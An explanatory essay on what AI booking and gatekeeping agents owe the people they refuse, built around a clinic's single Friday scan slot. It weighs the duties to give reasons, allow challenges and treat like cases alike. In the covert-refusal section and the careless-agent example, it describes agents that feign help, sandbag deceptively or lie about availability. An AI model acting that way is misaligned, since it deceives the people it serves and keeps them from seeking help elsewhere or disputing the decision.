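# Procedural duties of AI systems that refuse people's requests

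## What is an AI gatekeeper, and what happens when it refuses someone?

A gatekeeper is a person, body or system that decides whether someone gets what they have asked for. Doctors' receptionists, loan officers, benefits offices and assistants who manage someone's diary are all gatekeepers. Organisations now give some of this work to AI agents, which are programs built on a language model that can hold a conversation and also take actions, such as adding an appointment to a calendar. These agents will have to refuse some people. Lawyers and philosophers have long asked how officials should treat the people they refuse, and the same questions apply to these agents and to whoever runs them.

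Health care already has several such agents. Kayser (2026), in *Amazon is giving its patient-facing AI agents more to do*, reports that Amazon's cloud division now offers clinics agents that manage calls from patients on their own. The appointments that agents hand out are scarce. Kayser cites a 2025 survey in which patients in US cities waited an average of 23.5 days for a nonurgent physical with a family doctor. Health Data Management's *Sierra says an AI agent doubled mammogram bookings* (2026) covers a company whose agents book visits and answer questions about benefits. The doubling is the vendor's own figure, and it counts bookings, which may outnumber completed scans.

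### One slot on Friday

Suppose a clinic uses an agent like these to book scans. One slot is free on Friday, and three patients ask for it before the agent fills it. Ada asked first, but her need is routine. Ben asked later, but his doctor has marked his referral urgent. Chidi can attend only on Fridays. The agent books Ben, gives Ada an appointment on a Tuesday three weeks away, and refuses Chidi because it has no other Friday slot.

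Each patient has a claim, meaning a reason why something is owed to them and not just wanted by them. Ada's is her place in the queue, Ben's is the danger of waiting, and Chidi's is that a slot on any other day is useless to him. The agent can find it hard to tell a claim from a want. Chidi's need for a Friday looks like a claim if he looks after a disabled parent from Monday to Thursday, but like a want if he prefers to keep his other days free, and he might type the same sentence in both cases. Claims compete when they belong to different people and nobody can meet them all in full, as at the clinic on Friday.

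Whether Ben should get the slot is a question about what to decide. A procedural duty is a duty about how someone makes a decision and communicates it. Three such duties are candidates here:

- a duty to give reasons, which would mean telling Ada and Chidi the considerations on which the agent relied
- a duty to allow a challenge, which would mean giving them a practical way to dispute the booking before someone able to change it
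- a duty to treat like requests alike, so that two patients who differ in no relevant respect get the same answer.

Giving reasons and allowing a challenge both depend on notice, which means telling people that the answer is no or not yet. A patient who doesn't know about a refusal can't ask why or object. According to *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), an article on AI in public administration, procedural justice requires that people understand the grounds of a decision and have a real opportunity to contest it. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) describes contestation as "a credible second look" and calls for defined timelines, a reviewer with guaranteed access to the record, and remedies. At the clinic, that might mean a staff member who answers Ada within a day, can open all three referrals and has the authority to move a booking. All three duties are only candidates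 so far, and people dispute whether the agent, the clinic or the company that trained the model would hold them.

### Ways of refusing

A refusal is a decision not to grant some or all of a request. Chidi asked for a scan on a Friday, and the agent refused the whole request.

In a partial refusal, the person gets some of what they asked for. The clinic's agent might book the blood test Chidi needs before his scan but not the scan itself. Chat assistants do something similar with risky questions. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* report that in September 2025 the company revised its written statement of how its models should behave, making "safe completion" the style of refusal it calls for. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that in a safe completion the model addresses the user's underlying need and leaves out the harmful details.

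A delay counts as a refusal when waiting leaves the person worse off. A minute on hold does almost no harm. Ada's three-week wait may cause her some worry and the loss of a day's leave she had already arranged, but the same wait could harm Ben much more, so the length of a delay is a poor guide to how serious a refusal it is.

An agent can also refer someone elsewhere. If it tells Chidi that the hospital across town scans on Fridays, he may end up no worse off than Ben. But if that hospital takes no patients from his district, he will have made a phone call only to be refused again. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), in which Anthropic sets out how its Claude models should behave, says that Claude should always be willing to tell users what it can't help with, even if it can't say why, so that they can look for help elsewhere.

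Covert refusal means withholding what someone asked for while appearing to help. The clinic's agent might promise Chidi that it will watch for a Friday appointment and then never check, or keep offering him Tuesdays until he gives up. This harms Chidi more than a plain no, because he keeps waiting when he could be ringing other hospitals. He also can't dispute the refusal, because he thinks the clinic is still trying. Askell and colleagues ask Claude to avoid one form of this, deceptive sandbagging, which means giving a deliberately worse answer while implying that it is the best the model can do. They say Claude may keep its reasons for declining to itself, but should be open about not helping.

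Li and colleagues offer some evidence of how common covert refusals are. They put 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 models and classified the 3,200 results by what the model did rather than what it said it would do, since the two often differ. In 77% of cases the model replied without complying. Of those refusals, 90% were explicit and 10% left the user to infer the refusal, while 23% gave no reason. The 10% is at best a loose upper bound on covert refusal among those replies, since it includes replies that express discomfort or reluctance, which most people would understand as a refusal. Every prompt was harmful, so the figures may not apply to a booking desk, where the requests are innocent and the difficulty is scarcity.

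AI systems may face some pressure towards covert refusal, because people seem to like it. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 480 participants to rate several kinds of response to a request. One kind, labelled partial compliance, was written to look cooperative while staying deliberately vague and never stating a refusal, which makes it closer to covert refusal than to an honest half-answer. It lowered ratings on measures such as helpfulness and satisfaction by less than half as much as a flat refusal did. However, the participants were playing a role and gave their ratings straight after reading. Someone with a real need might rate the response differently after learning a week later that the vagueness was deliberate. Zheng and colleagues also tested reward models, the programs that score a model's outputs during training, and these often ranked the vague style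 last among the refusals. An operator seeking high satisfaction scores would therefore push an agent towards vague refusals, while a developer training on those reward models would push it away from them.

Some people go without a service even though nobody decided to refuse them. *Patients Are Skipping Going to the Doctor* (Landymore, 2026) describes Emma, an AI receptionist at clinics in South Yorkshire that sometimes could not understand callers with broad local accents. One patient reported hanging up and not bothering to book. The clinics say the system takes many calls at once and eliminates waiting on the line, which may be true for callers it understands. Strictly, this was not a refusal, but it left the patient in Chidi's position, and with no decision to dispute.

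### Who is involved

The developer is the company that trains the model. The operator is the organisation that deploys it in a product or service, here the clinic. The user is the person in conversation with the model, here Ada, Ben or Chidi. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) instead uses "developer" for the customer who builds a product on OpenAI's models, whom Anthropic's document calls the operator.

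Operators can restrict what an agent does without telling it why. Askell and colleagues imagine an airline that instructs its agent not to discuss the weather. The agent should assume the instruction has a sensible business purpose, follow it, and tell customers who ask that it can't discuss the subject. Users typically don't see such instructions, so when the clinic's agent turns Chidi down, he can't tell whether the clinic wrote a rule against people like him, the developer trained the agent to refuse such requests, or the agent misread his message.

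A principal is a party on whose behalf an agent acts and whose instructions it follows. In Askell and colleagues' scheme, Claude's principals are Anthropic, operators and users, trusted roughly in that order. The ranking helps when the clinic and a patient want different things. It helps less on Friday, when three patients in separate conversations want the same slot, because all three rank equally.

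An outsider is someone dealing with an agent that works for someone else. Suppose a well-known scientist has a personal agent that reads her messages and turns away most of the people who want her time. A student who writes to ask for half an hour is an outsider. Askell and colleagues want Claude to be honest and considerate towards the other party in a negotiation without representing that party's interests, and the student could hope for about the same from the scientist's agent. Most people who write to a stranger want something they have no claim to. But the agent will also hear from the scientist's own doctoral student, who has a claim on her time because the student can't submit a thesis until she has read it.

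People are also starting to use AI agents to make their requests. *Zocdoc invites AI agents to book appointments on behalf of patients* (Hughes, 2026) reports on one booking company that now accepts these agents, which its chief executive calls a contrarian move. A hospital executive quoted in *Patients' AI agents are coming for appointment scheduling* (Bruce, 2026) thinks that health systems will have to block patients' agents or build their own. If Ada sends an agent to the clinic, she will learn about her three weeks' wait from the agent, and only as accurately as the agent reports it.

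An AI can also refuse someone when there is no queue, to protect people outside the conversation who have asked for nothing and will never know about the request. For example, a researcher might ask a general-purpose assistant how to make a dangerous pathogen and say that the work is for a vaccine. Askell and colleagues want Claude to refuse this even if the person asking is probably telling the truth, because the risk of helping someone who isn't is too high. An honest researcher may therefore be refused because of what someone else might do with the answer to the same request.

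### How an agent arrives at an answer

A language-model agent works from a conversation, which is a list of messages labelled by source. At the clinic, the list would hold the clinic's instructions, the patient's words and the contents of the calendar. OpenAI's October 2025 specification, revised again in August 2026, ranks instructions in this order: OpenAI's fixed rules, its adjustable rules, the operator's instructions, the user's instructions, and defaults that context can override. When two instructions conflict, the higher-ranked one takes precedence. Text from a tool or a quoted document has no authority by default. The model may generate hidden reasoning before it either writes a reply or calls a tool, such as the booking system. If it calls a tool, the result joins the conversation and the model runs again.

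The model produces all of this text by sampling. At each step it uses the conversation so far to compute how probable each possible next piece of text is, then draws one according to those probabilities. The same request can therefore get different answers, and a change of wording that shouldn't matter can change the probabilities. The process also keeps no separate record of the reasons for a booking. If Ada asks why she has to wait, the agent generates its explanation by sampling too. An explanation is faithful if it names the factors that actually produced the decision, which even a fluent and sensible-sounding explanation may not do.

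### The right answer badly reached, and the wrong one reached well

If urgent patients should come before routine ones, booking Ben is correct, but the agent could still follow a bad procedure. It might never open the referrals, and pick Ben because his message is the last and most insistent of the three. It might then mislead Ada about why she is waiting by falsely telling her that there was never a slot on Friday. And it might send Chidi no reply, so he wouldn't know that he should be looking elsewhere.

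Now suppose the agent reads all three referrals and applies the clinic's written rule that urgent cases go first. It tells Ada and Chidi that a more urgent patient needed the slot, without identifying Ben, and gives them the number of a member of staff who can change the booking. But Ben's surgery marked his routine scan as urgent by mistake, and Ada's symptoms have got worse since her doctor wrote the referral. The slot has gone to the wrong patient, although the agent did nothing careless with the information it had. Because the agent told Ada that the decision was based on urgency, she knows to mention her worsening symptoms when she rings.

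A manager who checked only which patient got the slot would find fault with the careful agent and none with the careless one.

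## Why might a refused person be owed more than a correct decision?

The manager who checks only which patient got the slot is applying a view some philosophers defend, that a way of deciding is as good as the decisions it produces. On that view, a clinic that has given Friday's slot to the patient with the strongest claim owes Ada and Chidi nothing more. Other philosophers think the clinic does owe them something, but they disagree about why, and their arguments support different duties.

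An argument for a procedural duty has to show that Ada herself has a complaint when the clinic neglects it, not just that the clinic would do well to explain itself. *In Defense of Directed Duties* (Jonker 2017) gives the example of a promise to help Stephanie move house. The person who made the promise ought to help, and also owes the help to Stephanie. If he doesn't turn up, she has a complaint that her neighbours lack. By contrast, a clinic may have good reason to keep tidy records without owing them to Ada.

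### Fewer wrong refusals

One argument is that refusals can be mistaken. The clinic ought to give the slot to the patient with the strongest claim, but its agent works from a file that may be wrong or out of date. The patient often knows what the file leaves out, but she will mention it only if she knows she was refused, knows why and can reach someone who can change the decision. So the clinic should tell her about the refusal, give its reasons and let her object.

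This fits Ada, whose symptoms have got worse since her doctor wrote the referral. It also fits Chidi, though in his case the likely mistake is that the agent misread his message. If it tells him that it treated Friday as a preference, he can reply that he looks after a parent on the other days. The Blog of the APA (2023) gives a similar example from lending. A student with no credit history can tell a bank's adviser that she is a student and get a better offer, while an automated system may never consider that. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) adds that disclosure exposes bias and gives organisations an incentive to find out how their own systems work.

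This argument depends on how often refusals are wrong, because explanations would correct almost nothing if the files were nearly always right and patients seldom had anything to add. But nobody can tell in advance which refusals are wrong, so a clinic that wants to catch them has to give reasons to everyone it refuses, including the many it refused correctly.

The need to correct mistakes strongly supports a right to challenge a refusal, and it supports giving reasons because they help people make that challenge. It gives less support to consistency. When two patients with the same need get different answers, one answer may be a mistake, so comparing answers is an easy way to look for errors. But if two identical patients want one slot, the clinic must refuse one of them even if it has made no mistake. The philosopher John Broome would have the clinic draw lots in that case.

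### An answer to someone who can reason

Now suppose Ada's file is accurate and nothing she could say would get her the slot. Several legal theorists think she would still have a complaint if the clinic moved her to a Tuesday without hearing from her or explaining why. Ada can understand reasons and offer her own. When you decide something important about a person with that ability, respecting her means listening to her and explaining your decision. A clinic that does neither is treating her as an object.

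Jeremy Waldron, in *The Concept and the Rule of Law* (2008), contrasts applying a rule to a person with deciding what to do about a rabid animal or a derelict house, because a person has a point of view that the procedure has to attend to. Laurence Tribe, in *American Constitutional Law* (1978), connects being a person with being consulted before being acted on. Buijsman, in *Accuracy is not all you need!* (2026), quotes the philosophers Meyerson and Mackenzie, who think that defendants should have the chance to speak "even if this is not necessary to reach the right result". *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* (2021) treats answering to people as a moral duty for public bodies, not a matter of expediency.

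Frank Michelman's *Formal and Associational Aims in Procedural Due Process* (1977) separates two things a person may want for their own sake: to take part in the decision, and to learn the reasons for it. If the clinic had already made a final decision, asking for Ada's views would be a charade, and she might well resent it. The clinic could still tell her its reasons without any pretence.

These writers had in mind courts and public offices, where one person answers another. When the refusal comes from software, it is harder to say who is showing the respect. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, thinks that asking an automated system for its reasons is as misplaced as asking a cloud why it rained on you. She allows that a system may have reasons by proxy, those of the organisation using it, but points out that organisations often keep these hidden too. If a clinic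 has written down "urgent cases first", its agent can pass on that reason and its staff can defend it, but a clinic that left the agent to find its own way of ranking patients may have no reason to give.

Respect strongly supports a duty to give reasons, and gives fairly strong support to letting people speak before a decision. It gives less support to a right to reopen the decision afterwards. It gives little support to consistency, since a clinic could answer each patient courteously while judging their requests by different standards.

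### Knowing enough to plan and to object

Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, gives a more detailed argument based on the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's idea that a right limits what decision-makers may do, where the limit is needed to prevent unacceptable results. She therefore has to show that a right to explanation protects an important and widely shared interest that is under threat, that explanations protect this interest better than the alternatives do, and that the burden is tolerable, meaning that nobody could reasonably reject the arrangement.

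She calls the interest informed self-advocacy. It covers being able to represent your interests to the people who make the rules, to adjust your behaviour to the rules, and to hold decision-makers to account for mistakes. She thinks it has the necessary importance in hierarchical institutions that people can't realistically avoid. In one of her cases, the Washington, D.C., school system used a complex scoring model to help decide which teachers to dismiss, and the dismissed teachers could find nobody to explain why they had lost their jobs.

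Ada can use an explanation in each of these ways. If she knows the decision was based on urgency, she can ask her doctor to update the referral, dispute Friday's booking, or tell the clinic that three weeks is too long for a routine patient.

Vredenburgh uses the case of Kyle Behm to argue that people need more than evidence of unfairness, even though evidence alone would be easier to provide. Behm, an American with a diagnosis of bipolar disorder, failed to get a series of low-skilled jobs he was qualified for. Employers had given him personality tests, and a friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest grade. His father, a retired lawyer, saw possible discrimination and filed a complaint. Vredenburgh observes that most applicants have no lawyer in the family and wouldn't have known what to make of the same evidence.

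An explanation must be accurate enough to use and simple enough to understand, and tailoring one to each person would be expensive. Vredenburgh therefore proposes that decision-makers owe people the general rules and the reasons for them, together with free expert help. She cites an Australian scheme that looked for overpaid benefits by assuming claimants earned their yearly income evenly across the year, and so sent false debt notices to people with seasonal work. Once campaigners publicised the method, people could correct the errors without knowing how the government had handled their own files.

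A general rule would be enough for Ada, but probably not for Chidi. "Urgent cases first" is true, but he couldn't learn from it that the agent mistook his need for a preference. Knowing the general rule helps people find faults in the rule itself, as in Australia, but is much less useful when the agent has misread one person's request.

*What We Informationally Owe Each Other* (Rubel, Castro and Pham, 2021) looks more closely at what people need to know. The Red Cross refused a job to Catherine Taylor of Arkansas after a screening company confused her with a woman of the same name in Illinois, who faced a drug charge. Carmen Arroyo wanted her severely injured son to move into her apartment so that she could care for him. A screening company told the manager that the son had a disqualifying record, but not what was in it, and the manager turned him down. The son had never been convicted of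 a crime. Taylor at least knew which accusation she had to disprove, but Arroyo did not.

Rubel and colleagues derive two kinds of claim from such cases. The first is based on practical agency, the ability to act on your values. It entitles you to information about a decision system when the system has restricted what you can do, the effects on your life are serious, and the information would help you correct or soften them. Practical agency also supports a claim to correct false data. The second kind is based on cognitive agency, the ability to make sense of your own life, and requires only that the stakes are high. Other considerations can override either kind of claim.

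People may need information to understand their situation even when they can't act on it. If Chidi has no other hospital to try and can't come on another day, information can't help him act, but without it he may conclude that the clinic passes over people like him, when in fact it gave the slot to an urgent patient. The need for understanding also explains why it is wrong to falsely tell Ada that there was never a slot on Friday, even if the truth would have made no difference to what she did. Rubel and colleagues follow the philosopher Thomas Hill in thinking that even a kind lie wrongs someone by preventing them from understanding their own situation. Similarly, Vaassen (2022) argues in *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* that an opaque system can threaten people's autonomy even when it does its job excellently.

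Cordasco and Véliz (2026) doubt that self-advocacy can support a general right to explanation. An explanation helps people advocate for themselves only if it is accurate and they can check it. They argue that demanding such explanations makes decisions worse when the criteria have to be discovered along the way. They would instead base any duty to give full explanations on legality, fairness and trust. Their objection hardly applies to the clinic, which wrote down its criterion beforehand. It is more serious for an agent that has to choose which of two hundred students a scientist should meet.

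Within those limits, the argument from planning strongly supports giving reasons and allowing challenges. Vredenburgh thinks that each needs the other, because an explanation can't overturn a refusal if there is no appeal, and people can't tell whether to appeal without an explanation. The argument also gives some support to consistency, because Ada can't plan around a rule that the agent applies only on some days. Vredenburgh also cautions that where there are few ways to get something valuable, it may be better to create more of them than to explain the existing ones in greater detail. For example, a second Friday slot would help Chidi more than even the best explanation.

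### Trust after consent

Kim and Routledge (2022) argue in *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist* that when a person consents to a company's use of her data, she relies on some explanation of what the company will do to her. A company that uses machine learning can't explain this fully in advance because it can't predict what the system will infer. In their view, her consent is therefore incomplete unless the company also gives her grounds to trust it with whatever it couldn't foresee. Kim and Routledge hold that only a readiness to explain afterwards can provide those grounds, and conclude that informed consent already includes a right to a later explanation.

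They divide that right into two kinds. Someone whom the company has harmed or wronged can demand a remedial explanation. Someone who has suffered no harm can ask for an updating explanation, to decide whether to keep trusting the company. Their main example of the remedial kind is a married couple who applied for the Apple Card. His credit limit was twenty times hers, although they filed joint tax returns and she had the higher credit score. A customer service representative blamed the algorithm for the difference.

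If Ben's need really was greater, the clinic hasn't wronged Ada by booking him, and she can ask only for an update on how it used her referral. The same goes for Chidi, unless the agent misread him. A student who writes to a scientist's agent never consented, and Kim and Routledge accept that the right loses much of its basis where consent wasn't needed. Their claim that only explanations can supply the assurance also looks too strong, since an independent inspector or a promise of compensation might reassure Ada just as well.

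This leaves moderate support for giving reasons, but only to people who handed over their data. The case for letting people challenge a refusal holds mainly when something has gone wrong, and the case for consistency holds only as far as the clinic led patients to expect it.

### Being considered

The clinic could publish a booking rule that gives the slot to whoever wrote last, and explain it to every patient. Ada would then know exactly why she lost and could write later next time, but nobody would have considered how much she needs the scan.

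*What we owe to decision-subjects* (Grant, Behrends and Basl, 2023) argues that existing defences of transparency miss something of this kind. It holds that decision-makers owe duties of consideration to the people they decide about, and that using automated systems sometimes violates those duties. The duties are both epistemic and practical, covering what a decision-maker believes and what it does with those beliefs. At the clinic, someone or something has to find out what Ada needs and then take that need into account when making the booking. The careless agent never opened the referrals, so it failed to find out. An agent that read them all and still chose the most insistent patient would have ignored what it learned.

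Whoever makes the decision has to judge how much finding out is enough. Lee-Stronach argues in *Duty and Ignorance* that theories based on duty can use decision theory to evaluate the moral importance of information. In decision theory, the value of information depends on how likely it is to change the choice and on how much is then at stake. Opening three referrals takes seconds and will often change who gets the slot, whereas ringing three doctors takes an afternoon and usually won't. In this case, though, ringing them would have exposed the mistake in Ben's referral.

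A sceptic could say that Ada can complain only about what the clinic does to her, not about what it believes. Osborne's *What do we epistemically owe to each other?* describes orthodox positions on which people owe each other either nothing in how they form beliefs or only ordinary epistemic responsibility. But an agent that ranks three patients without opening their files fails to meet even the ordinary standard.

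Grant and colleagues treat violations of these duties as a weighty reason against using opaque systems. The clinic may be unable to tell whether the agent considered the request at all, because the agent's account of its choice may not reflect how it made that choice.

The duty of consideration is the best argument for consistency. If only relevant needs affect the booking, two patients with the same needs should usually get the same answer. Consideration supports the duties to give reasons and allow a challenge less directly. Reasons are evidence that the clinic considered Ada, and a challenge gives it a second chance to do so. The duty of consideration also extends beyond refusals, because the clinic owes it to Ben too.

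### What an outweighed claim leaves behind

Ada may still have a claim even if Ben's need outweighs her place in the queue. Bernard Williams argued in *Ethical Consistency* (1965) that an obligation can still have force after someone has rightly acted against it, unlike a belief, which a person gives up when a conflicting belief turns out to be true. Suppose a man misses lunch with a friend because he stopped to help at an accident. He did the right thing, but he owes the friend a phone call. Philosophers call what is left of the original obligation a moral remainder.

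Kiesewetter (2023), in *Pro Tanto Rights and the Duty to Save the Greater Number*, defends a view of rights that helps explain why a refused person might be owed more than a correct decision. He thinks a moral claim against someone counts towards what they ought to do but doesn't settle it. A stronger consideration can then defeat the claim without showing that it never existed.

On this view the clinic owes Ada more than it owes someone who never asked for a scan. It should at least tell her that she has lost the slot and why, and it might offer her the next cancellation. If Chidi is a carer, he could expect to be offered another Friday slot before other patients, or to be given the number of a hospital that scans on Fridays. If he only prefers Fridays, he had no claim to a Friday slot, and the clinic owes him only ordinary courtesy. The agent would have to ask him which is the case.

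One reply is that Ada never had a claim to Friday's slot. The queue may always have been first come, first served except for urgent cases, and if so, Ben's arrival didn't outweigh any claim of hers. That seems right if the clinic told patients about the rule. It works less well for Chidi, whose claim comes from his circumstances, not the clinic's rules. Another reply is that the man who missed lunch feels regret because he is decent, which doesn't prove that he owes anything. Williams did write largely about what the person who acts should feel, and nobody knows whether an AI agent could feel regret. But the clinic can put Ada at the top of the cancellation list even if no one feels regret.

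Moral remainders are a fairly good basis for duties to tell people that they have been refused and why. They do little to support a right to challenge the decision, because someone who was fairly refused has no mistake to correct, and they add nothing to the case for consistency. They mainly support a duty to make up for the refusal where possible, which goes beyond procedure.

### When people disagree about the rule

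The clinic's rule is open to dispute. Most patients would agree that urgency matters, but they might disagree about whether a slightly urgent patient should displace someone who has already waited three months, or the only patient who can't come on another day. Norman Daniels, a philosopher, and James Sabin, a psychiatrist, studied this problem among American health insurers that had to refuse some treatments. In *Limits to Health Care* (1997) and the later book *Setting Limits Fairly*, they argued that people committed to fairness still don't share principles detailed enough to settle such cases. But such people can agree on a fair process, they argued, which gives those who lose a reason to accept a decision as legitimate even if they think it wrong.

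Daniels and Sabin call their standard accountability for reasonableness. It has four conditions:

- Publicity: the organisation makes its decisions about limits, and the reasons for them, open to everyone.
- Relevance: those reasons are ones that fair-minded people would accept as relevant to meeting varied needs with limited resources.
- Revision and appeal: people can challenge particular decisions, and the organisation can change its policies in the light of new evidence and arguments.
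- Enforcement: some form of regulation makes sure that the organisation meets the other conditions.

A clinic that gave Friday slots to the patients whose insurers paid most would fail on relevance, even if it announced the policy openly. Revision might come too late to help Chidi this Friday. But if the clinic finds that carers keep losing out, it can reserve some slots for them, and Chidi's complaint would be part of the evidence. Enforcement means Ada doesn't have to rely on the clinic to check its own conduct.

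These conditions strongly support giving reasons and allowing challenges. But publicity only requires reasons for a policy, addressed to everyone, so Ada would get an explanation of her own refusal mainly through the appeal. Daniels and Sabin also compare the effect of publicity to the growth of case law. An organisation that has given its reasons in public must treat the next similar case the same way or explain the difference, which gives some support to consistency. Relevance is the weak point because people can disagree about who counts as fair-minded. A clinic could meet all four conditions and still adopt a bad rule, since the standard offers legitimacy but doesn't guarantee the right answer.

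### The case for judging by results

Opponents of these duties can argue that explanations and appeals take resources from other patients. Suppose the clinic refuses 40 people a week and gives each of them 15 minutes with a member of staff, which takes ten hours in total. If the same money would pay for five hours of a radiographer's time, the clinic could do ten more half-hour scans. On these invented figures, ten other patients miss out on scans so that 40 people can have their refusals explained, and those ten never find out. An appeal has a similar effect if it holds a slot open until the slot lapses.

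Buijsman describes several versions of the view. Alex London argues that in medicine, where doctors often can't say why a treatment works, preferring an explainable system to a more accurate one leads to missed diagnoses and needless tests. Maya Krishnan argues that people can detect discrimination from patterns in a system's outcomes without an account of its reasoning. Buijsman connects such arguments with John Rawls's idea of imperfect procedural justice, on which a trial procedure is just if it convicts the guilty and frees the innocent often enough. Taylor reaches a similar position for a different reason. People often want explanations that state reasons, and opaque systems may have none, so she would judge the systems by their effects on people.

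A related challenge appeals to the views of the refused people themselves. *Shouldn't it matter to the victim?*, an essay about the difference between doing harm and allowing it, objects to moral distinctions that don't matter, in the right way, to the potential victims. Ada might well give up her explanation for a slightly better chance of an early scan, but that wouldn't show that the explanation is worthless to her, because people often give up things they value to get something they want more. And she would probably mind a lie about Friday's slot even if she lost nothing by it.

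Buijsman's own reply accepts, for the sake of argument, that outcomes are what matter. But a system's accuracy is a poor guide to the final decisions when people make them using its advice. In one experiment he cites, participants judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. They were right 55.5% of the time alone and 53.9% of the time with advice from an AI that was 86% accurate, because they usually stuck to their first answer when the AI disagreed. In another, 181 recruiters assessed job candidates, and those with an 85% accurate system did worse than those with a 75% accurate one, apparently because they made less effort. These results are relevant to the clinic's staff member who reviews a booking, but much less so to an agent that books alone.

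They also don't show that explanations would help. Buijsman acknowledges that standard AI explanations have made little or no difference to people's performance, although explanations designed for a particular task did better in a few studies. He also concedes that the argument from outcomes gives no reason to object to an opaque system if it produces better results overall.

The cost objection also applies unevenly to the three duties. Telling Ada in one sentence that a more urgent patient needed the slot takes an AI agent almost no effort, although checking that this is true may take a lot. Consistency may save money, since fewer people will complain. The staffed appeal takes the ten hours, so the objection is strongest against the right to challenge, and it is a good reason to reserve human review for refusals that do serious harm. Courts have also had to decide how to balance the risk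 of error against the cost of procedure.

Much depends on what counts as an outcome. If being kept uninformed is bad for Chidi, someone who cares only about outcomes can count it as a bad outcome, and then disagrees with Rubel and colleagues mainly about how much it matters. If being kept uninformed doesn't count, that person has to accept that the clinic does nothing wrong by lying to Ada whenever the lie has no further effects. Taylor admits that it is unclear how well a focus on outcomes can protect fairness and autonomy.

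Measuring outcomes can also miss individuals. A monthly audit might show that 98% of Friday slots went to the right patient, but not that Ada was among the other 2%. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, accept that sometimes only an explanation would catch an unjustified decision, but they think such cases are too rare and scattered to support a general right. How rare they are at the clinic depends on how often referrals are wrong or out of date. The clinic could review a sample of old files to estimate how often this happens, but the files won't include worsening symptoms like Ada's unless someone gave the patient a reason to mention them.

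## Who owes the duty, and which refusals call for it?

Most refusals in ordinary life come without an explanation, and nobody has grounds to complain. You can refuse to lend a neighbour your car without saying why, and a baker can turn down a wedding cake order without showing the couple the order book. American law largely protects this freedom. *Prohibiting Sexual Orientation Discrimination in Public Accommodations* (2015) describes a presumption that a business may refuse to contract with anyone unless a statute says otherwise, as anti-discrimination statutes do for some grounds of refusal.

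Good reasons support this freedom. Explaining why you won't lend the car may mean admitting that you don't trust your neighbour's driving. And if every request created a duty to explain, anyone could make work for strangers just by asking. A student who sent the same message to 300 scientists would be owed 300 explanations, and AI agents make such messages almost effortless to send.

However, someone who is free to refuse without giving a reason still shouldn't mislead. A baker who promises to look for a free date but doesn't intend to is refusing covertly, and almost everyone has a duty not to do that. The more demanding duties, to give reasons, hear appeals and treat people alike, need some special justification because private people don't normally have them.

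### What changes the ordinary case

High stakes alone don't create a procedural duty. Turning down a marriage proposal can hurt someone far more than moving a scan to Tuesday, but nobody thinks the person who proposed should get an appeal. Once something else has created a duty, the stakes affect how much procedure is reasonable. A clinic should review the refusal of an urgent scan faster than the refusal of a routine one. When the researcher asks an assistant about a pathogen, the stakes are high on both sides, because a refusal may delay a vaccine and a detailed explanation may help a poisoner.

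Someone who turns down a proposal is deciding about their own life, whereas the clinic is dividing up scans that exist for its patients, which is usually what people mean when they say that a gatekeeper has a public function. The scientist's free hours are her own. But suppose she also sits on a panel that awards research grants, and her agent sorts the applications. The grant money isn't hers, so a rejected applicant can expect reasons that a student asking for a chat can't, even if her agent sends both refusals. The general-purpose assistant is harder to place, since its developer is a company selling a product, but some people use it as they would once have used a public library.

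Dependence on a gatekeeper often goes with a lack of alternatives, but not always. Ada could go to another clinic, but if that meant getting a new referral and joining the back of another queue, she depends on this one. The scientist's doctoral student depends on her even more, having spent years on a thesis that only she can approve. A stranger studying a beetle on which she is the only living expert would also have no alternative, but he has made no arrangement with her, and his bad luck doesn't give him a claim to her time. Dependence seems to create a duty only when the gatekeeper has invited or accepted it. A lack of alternatives then makes the duty more demanding, as it does for Chidi if no other hospital will take him. The pathogen researcher, by contrast, can usually turn to colleagues and journals.

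A promise can create a duty by itself, but only a duty to do what was promised. If the clinic's website says that urgent patients go first and everyone else in order of request, Ada can hold the clinic to that. If the scientist's page says that she answers every student, she owes even the stranger a reply. Developers' published documents are not quite promises. Askell and colleagues, for example, warn that training is imperfect and that Claude's behaviour may not always match the ideals they describe. A researcher who gets an evasive answer from Claude can complain that Anthropic fell short of its stated aims, but can't claim that it guaranteed a better answer.

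Scale is the condition most particular to AI. One receptionist's prejudice affects only the people who ring that receptionist, but if every clinic in a city uses the same model and it misreads carers as fussy, Chidi will get the same answer wherever he rings. Scale can also turn harmless private choices into a serious obstacle. Suppose hundreds of scientists use agents built on one model that tends to screen out messages in clumsy English. Each scientist is only exercising her ordinary freedom, but a student from abroad can no longer reach any of them. Scale isn't enough by itself to create the duty, though, since a chess program that refuses millions of illegal moves a day owes nobody a hearing.

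These cases suggest that a gatekeeper owes people reasons for a refusal and a chance to challenge it if the gatekeeper divides up something for other people's benefit, has accepted their reliance, or has promised them a procedure. How much the gatekeeper owes depends on the stakes, the alternatives and the scale. The clinic would owe Ada and Chidi a good deal. The scientist would also owe her doctoral student a good deal, but would owe the stranger only honesty. The assistant's developer would owe the researcher an open refusal and, because the same rule refuses so many people, probably a public account of the rule.

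### Innkeepers and carriers

Centuries ago, English judges had to decide when a private business may not refuse a customer. *Public Accommodations Parlance*, a law review note on businesses open to the public, describes the duties they placed on certain trades, including innkeepers and common carriers, who transport goods for anyone as a business. In White's Case (1586), the court held that an innkeeper with room could not unreasonably refuse a traveller. In Rex v. Ivens (1835), the court held an innkeeper liable for refusing a traveller who arrived at midnight on a Sunday, because an innkeeper "is not to select his guests".

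These duties required innkeepers to provide a bed, but not to explain a refusal. Still, when a rule permits only some refusals, the reason matters, and an innkeeper who was sued needed a defence such as having no free rooms. Once Ben had the Friday slot, the clinic could likewise tell Ada that it was taken. But the rule wouldn't have helped the clinic decide who should get the slot, just as it wouldn't have helped an innkeeper choose between three travellers asking for the last bed.

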